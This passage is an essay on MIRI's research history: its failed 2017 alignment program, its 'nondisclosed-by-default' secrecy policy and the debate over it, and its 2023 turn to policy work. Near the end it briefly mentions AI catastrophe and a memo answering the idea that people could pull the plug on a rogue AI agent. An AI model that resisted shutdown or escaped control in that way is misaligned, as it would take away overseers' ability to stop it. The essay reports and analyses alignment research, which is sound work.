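A year later, in the December 2019 fundraising post, Soares gave a more mixed report. He described "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week than the week before. The post gives a very abstract example: researchers would notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparing things, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Separate pieces of theory would then turn out to be the same, and the whole would become simpler. But Soares had expected faster progress and more exciting results by then, and he was disappointed by how long the work had taken. The post predicted such results "reasonably soon".

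That disappointment bears on the claim about engineers. Soares had spent the time clearing up confusions and repairing theoretical frameworks. If this was what held the research back, extra programmers could help only so much, because the research was short of ideas rather than code. MIRI drew a different conclusion and remained optimistic that more staff hours would speed up the work. We can't rule that out, because we don't know how fast a smaller team would have progressed. But MIRI had roughly doubled its research team in two years, and its reports had become less positive.

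The exciting results did not come, and in December 2020 MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the effort to find practical foundations for alignable AI without gradient descent had "largely failed". The phrase meant specifically that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the effort to keep it as their main work. The verdict applies most directly to the first of the three themes, but MIRI also reported turning away from the 2017 directions as a whole.

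Soares named three possible causes and did not know which was to blame:

- MIRI might have carried out the project badly.
- The problem might simply be very hard.
- The underlying theory might be wrong.

The cause matters because a better team could try again if MIRI had carried out a sound idea badly, but would also fail if the theory was wrong. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, because MIRI had received more than $6 million in support that year and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. MIRI did not blame the pandemic. Many of its researchers had moved to quieter places and lived and worked in groups, and MIRI found that they tested important questions sooner and changed course more readily as a result. It counted the decision to leave the 2017 directions as the largest of these changes.

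The decision was partly about time, so it did not depend on settling the cause. Research that needs twenty years is of no use if AGI arrives in ten, even if its theory is right. Soares felt the work was moving too slowly, given how near AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed, and concluded that it was better to look for something with a real chance of being ready in time. MIRI had begun the program partly because it was worried about time, so the main change was in how fast it believed the work could go.

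Some staff left MIRI as it moved away from work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the 2017 directions, and some turned to new experiments. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and thought finding mistakes in their approach might revive the projects. The leadership remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives it had seen from the rest of the field. It considered hosting a wider range of approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying over ideas from the 2017 work. In 2023 the organization changed course more sharply and put policy and public communication first, as MIRI (2024) announced.

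In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Just over two years later, the two most senior of its three originators had given up on it as their main work, though a few colleagues had not. The December 2019 forecast was less accurate still, because it was for better results soon and came only a year before the verdict. Soares had felt steadily less confused throughout that year, but this feeling, MIRI's main measure of success in deconfusion, turned out to be a poor guide to whether the project would work.

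A later remark by MIRI employee Duncan Sabien may concern the same research. In the discussion of a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), he described an ambitious "research push of 2020/2021" that involved many people. He thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Sabien did not link this push to the program that began in 2017, and the dates overlap only partly, so it could equally have been a successor.

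### What reached the public

The new directions did yield one result that MIRI intended to publish. While focusing on them, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which belongs to agent foundations. The problem concerns an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe, and that wants to build a successor with the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent would like to prove that anything the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that could prove this about a successor with its own assumptions could prove anything, including falsehoods. The simplest way out is to give each successor weaker assumptions than its maker, but then the line of successors eventually has to end. Researchers call the desired agents "tiling" because each could build another like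 itself, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

In a footnote to the 2018 post, MIRI promised a paper on the solution "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In its fundraiser that autumn, MIRI described its recent public results as small by comparison. It still called the paper "forthcoming" in its review of 2018, published in May 2019, and distinguished it from a public result by Sam Eisenstat, who had solved a version of the problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. Soares's paper is not among the write-ups that MIRI highlighted in December 2019 or December 2020, and it seems never to have appeared.

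MIRI does not seem to have published a technical account of the program either. Its 2020 update named two pieces of public research as the year's most interesting, but both belonged to other lines of work. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. The only known details of the new directions are the three themes, the use of Haskell and dependent types, and the remark about order theory. Without a description of what MIRI built and where it failed, nobody outside MIRI can tell which of Soares's three causes was the real one, or avoid repeating the attempt.

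## Why MIRI kept results private and set outreach aside

Outsiders know little about the new research directions because of the "nondisclosed-by-default" policy that MIRI announced in the same post. Most results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of "a specific anticipated safety upside". This reversed the normal academic practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to.

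The policy covered most results, but MIRI went on publishing some of its mathematics. It also wanted to choose the audience for each result, so it might share one finding with everyone and another only with safety groups that kept their own work private. Researchers could negotiate different terms. Evan Hubinger joined in 2019 on the understanding that his work would be public by default, though he still meant to hold back anything he thought posed a meaningful risk. His rule differed from MIRI's mainly in how it treated results that nobody had yet judged, which were public under his rule and private under MIRI's.

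### The case for privacy

Soares offered his reasons as a description of his own thinking, and did not claim that they would persuade every rational person. First, he believed MIRI would reach important insights sooner if its researchers did not have to write them up or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. He also found academic papers a poor way to report deconfusion. He knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could say "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", and Y usually sounds obvious once someone has said it.

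Soares also doubted that outsiders would lose much. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI had written them. He concluded that outsiders were not getting much out of his "current ramblings". But he apologized for doing a "pretty bad job" of explaining in his academic papers what had confused him. Readers may have missed the point because of the writing, and if so, MIRI needed to explain its work more clearly rather than share less of it.

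Soares gave focus as a third reason, though he did not consider it a major one. He noted that early-stage science has often come from people working alone or far from their colleagues, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating a new idea into the language others use. Ben Pace, a commenter on Bensinger's page, found this convincing and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited his isolated work from 1945 to 1948 with giving him confidence in his own judgment. This argument supports leaving researchers alone while they work more strongly than it supports withholding what they find.

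Soares put more weight on self-censorship. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might also help someone build AGI faster, and checking for this took a lot of thought. Many of them, including Soares, noticed that they flinched away from ideas they had not yet checked. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and put off considering its dangers until they wanted to release it more broadly.

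The evidence for this is the researchers' own reports, and people who enjoy a retreat may overrate what they achieved there. Still, the effect is plausible. David Manheim, another commenter, recognized it from biosecurity, where experts avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give someone the idea. He agreed that separating what people think about from what they discuss has a real downside. MIRI could have avoided much of this problem by discussing ideas in private and publishing whatever passed a review. It would then have had to spend time on reviews and writing, so the case for the stricter policy depends heavily on the need for speed.

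### Would the research speed up AI?

The remaining reason was the danger of advancing capabilities. Soares explained it with two analogies for how successful alignment research might turn out.

In the harmless case, the research would resemble interval arithmetic. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so ordinary calculations contain small rounding errors. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. To find the square root of a number between 2 and 3, a program takes the root of each end, then rounds the lower result down and the upper result up:

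√2 = 1.41421…, rounded down to 1.414

√3 = 1.73205…, rounded up to 1.733

The answer must lie within [1.414, 1.733]. This guarantee is useful, but the program has to compute two roots instead of one, so nobody would use the method to speed up a calculation. If MIRI's insights were like this, spreading them as widely as possible would be best.

In the worrying case, MIRI's results would resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though it can't recognize a cat by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. For example, a common measure of a classifier's error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the model is shown a cat and gives "cat" a 90 percent chance, its error is about 0.11. At 10 percent, the error is about 2.30. Gradient descent then adjusts the model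 to reduce this number, a use of probability that the mathematicians who first studied games of chance could not have foreseen.

MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, and might need years to see where an idea led. Soares therefore favored delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

This worry matters less if the deep learning of 2018 was already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's concepts would then have no time to change how people built it and would mainly be useful for making existing systems safer. MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if there was little. The policy had some justification either way, since working quickly matters more when time is short and the risk of advancing capabilities matters more when it is long. But short timelines also make the policy's main drawback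 worse, because other researchers have less chance to build on anything MIRI releases late.

MIRI gave no estimate of the danger. A member of a small team that later worked with Soares under a confidentiality arrangement roughly estimated a related risk, that Soares's way of thinking would spread through alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. The researcher guessed that this way of thinking had a 15 percent chance of being useful for capabilities. If it was useful, it had perhaps a 15 percent chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and a 50 percent chance if the team talked to many people. Multiplying these gives about 2 percent with caution and 7.5 percent without. The researcher concluded that the team had too little evidence for its fear and should have shared more.

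### The costs MIRI accepted

The post concedes five costs:

1. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge their ability.
2. Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights.
3. MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside colleagues.
4. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
5. Keeping secrets would bring social costs and extra administration.

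MIRI planned to work hard to offset the first drawback and was not very worried about the second. It expected to bear the full effect of the other three, but still forecast "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". Soares explained that MIRI could adopt the policy in 2018 because money had become less scarce and outreach no longer seemed to be what MIRI did best.

The commenters on Bensinger's page focused mostly on the first two drawbacks. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its work, so he suggested posting even rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems that pursue their goals only mildly, understood MIRI's reasons but did not want to spend years rediscovering what MIRI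 already knew. TurnTrout's objection is serious because the post itself mentions limits on optimization as a question MIRI's work might help answer.

A single organization can in principle avoid some of this duplication. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the ideal as a place where the best researchers gather, open internally but closed to outsiders, and says MIRI had not lived up to it.

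Some evidence suggests that MIRI was not always open internally either. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, described its early secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She wrote that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because a truthful answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also recalled that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that discussing it could make it arrive sooner.

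Taylor left more than a year before the 2018 post, so her account covers the private work that began in 2017, not the later policy. Soares replied that he believed she was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but felt she had misunderstood some of their conversations. Another reply pointed out that military and intelligence organizations routinely keep projects secret from colleagues, but MIRI's aim was to let its researchers think together freely. Letting people say "I have a secret project" without describing it would have protected the ideas almost as well and caused less awkwardness.

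Donors could not tell from outside whether MIRI was silent because its results were dangerous or because it had none. Funding anyone who claimed to have important secrets would invite abuse, but refusing would give researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas to get funding. A few large donors could review the private work and vouch for it, but MIRI did not publicly adopt such an arrangement. Donors could also judge an organization only by what it publishes, and accept that some of their money pays for work nobody will see.

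MIRI's income fell less than MIRI had feared. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12 percent less than in an exceptional 2017, and the number of new donors fell by 27 percent. The nondisclosure policy can explain little of this decline, since MIRI announced it only in late November. Open Philanthropy, one anonymous cryptocurrency investor and a grantmaking fund for long-term causes gave more than half the money, so MIRI depended less on convincing the public.

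Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work. Other AI researchers followed the policy with interest. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. Clark also wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI*, that many AI researchers were privately considering when to withhold work. OpenAI had predicted in its April 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

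### What the public scores reveal

Scott Garrabrant's grades for the public research are the best available data on MIRI's output in 2018. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) explains the scale, on which 1 means "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". The grades depend on the year's most important results, so many small ones do not add up to a high score.

| Area of research | Forecast | Actual |
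|---|---|---|
| Modeling a world larger than the agent | 3 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Trusting a successor or other delegate | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping a system's parts from working against one another | 2 | 2 |
| Other alignment research | 2 | 2 |

The review of 2018 still lists around thirty write-ups by MIRI and its associates, many of them short posts and some by interns and contractors. Part of the shortfall also comes from how Garrabrant dated one result. Sam Eisenstat solved a problem about reasoners who are uncertain about mathematics, and Garrabrant graded the result 2. It was written up in 2018, but Garrabrant did not count it toward that year because Eisenstat had found the solution in 2017. Counting it would have raised the first area's score from 1 to 2.

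MIRI kept more work private than Garrabrant had expected, so the low scores could mean either that good results were kept private or that there were fewer good results. The scores cannot show which, because outsiders could not see most of the results of Clark's experiment. They also cannot show whether privacy brought the promised speed-up, because the experiment had no comparison group. MIRI's private program largely failed, but it might have gone even more slowly in public.

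### The argument against outreach

Ben Pace thought the policy was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but sensible for an organization wholly focused on research progress. Whether it was right for MIRI therefore depended on whether MIRI should have focused wholly on research.

Soares agreed that well-aimed outreach could be very valuable, but he thought it already made up most of the activity inspired by concern about AGI. Some people did outreach openly, and many researchers chose technical problems partly to draw others into the field. Soares named Paul Christiano as one of the few people attempting the core problems directly, and he believed MIRI could add more by joining them.

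His view of how ideas spread supported this choice. He argued that campaigning for AI safety in 1998 would have achieved little among serious scientists, who could tell that its advocates' ideas were still incoherent. The subject spread among machine learning researchers only after those advocates had clarified their arguments. If the same was true of alignment, MIRI should find clear concepts first and spread them afterward. MIRI's staff still spoke at conferences and gave interviews to journalists in 2018, and MIRI published a new edition of Yudkowsky's essays that year.

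### How MIRI reversed course

After the 2017 program failed, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It supported its older research on a smaller scale and published essays and long dialogues with other alignment researchers that described humanity's prospects as very poor. According to MIRI (2024), it began turning to public awareness and governance research in 2023, and alignment research, both its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research.

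Two developments persuaded MIRI that outreach might now work better than research. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Second, the public and politicians were more receptive than MIRI had expected. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, attended a forum at the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

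The outreach Soares had set aside in 2018 mostly meant influencing machine learning researchers, whereas the new effort was aimed at governments and the general public. It also needed less deconfusion. MIRI described its new case as much simpler and less technical than the old one. It argued that superintelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe if people build it before they are ready, and that they are nowhere near ready. Soares had expected ideas to spread once they became clear, but in 2023 interest in AI risk grew quickly because of a product that millions of people could try, even though alignment remained as confusing to MIRI as before.

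MIRI's announcement of the change in early 2024 included a dissent from a staff member, who accepted a push for regulation in the short term but thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage over the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted more technical and experimental work, for instance on how regulators could measure safety. The dissenter also wanted arguments directed at government scientists and the laboratories' decision-makers, who they thought would respond better to evidence than to philosophy.

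MIRI also parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) at first thought this was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, the commenter decided its members would be better off independent than in an organization "not hopeful about their work".

By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a team working on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million on research, which now consisted largely of governance work. Its first fundraiser in six years had a target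 of $6 million. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, which secured all the matching funds on offer, up to $1.6 million more.

The old policy still drew criticism in the discussion of that fundraiser, where a commenter complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work. The commenter wanted a description and cost breakdown of the projects that were safe to describe, and whatever MIRI could reveal about the dangerous ones, such as the hours spent on them. Duncan Sabien, speaking as an employee, replied that MIRI had made its research closed by default years earlier for fear of hastening superintelligence, but that people overestimated how much this explained. He said MIRI did not publish full lists of its outputs mainly because it wanted donors who would fund varied and unusual experiments without a detailed justification for each. Sabien thus distinguished secrecy about dangerous ideas from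 a broader reluctance to account for projects one by one, and the concern about hastening superintelligence supports only the secrecy.

MIRI does not seem to have formally ended the policy, but little of its current work depends on it. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for the first three subjects will also consider its long-term warnings. MIRI's governance team had six papers accepted at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, and the organization continued to call for a global halt to frontier AI development.

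MIRI now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". One of its latest memos responds to the suggestion that people could simply pull the plug on a rogue AI agent. In 2018, Soares had described that suggestion as one of the confusions of twenty years earlier.
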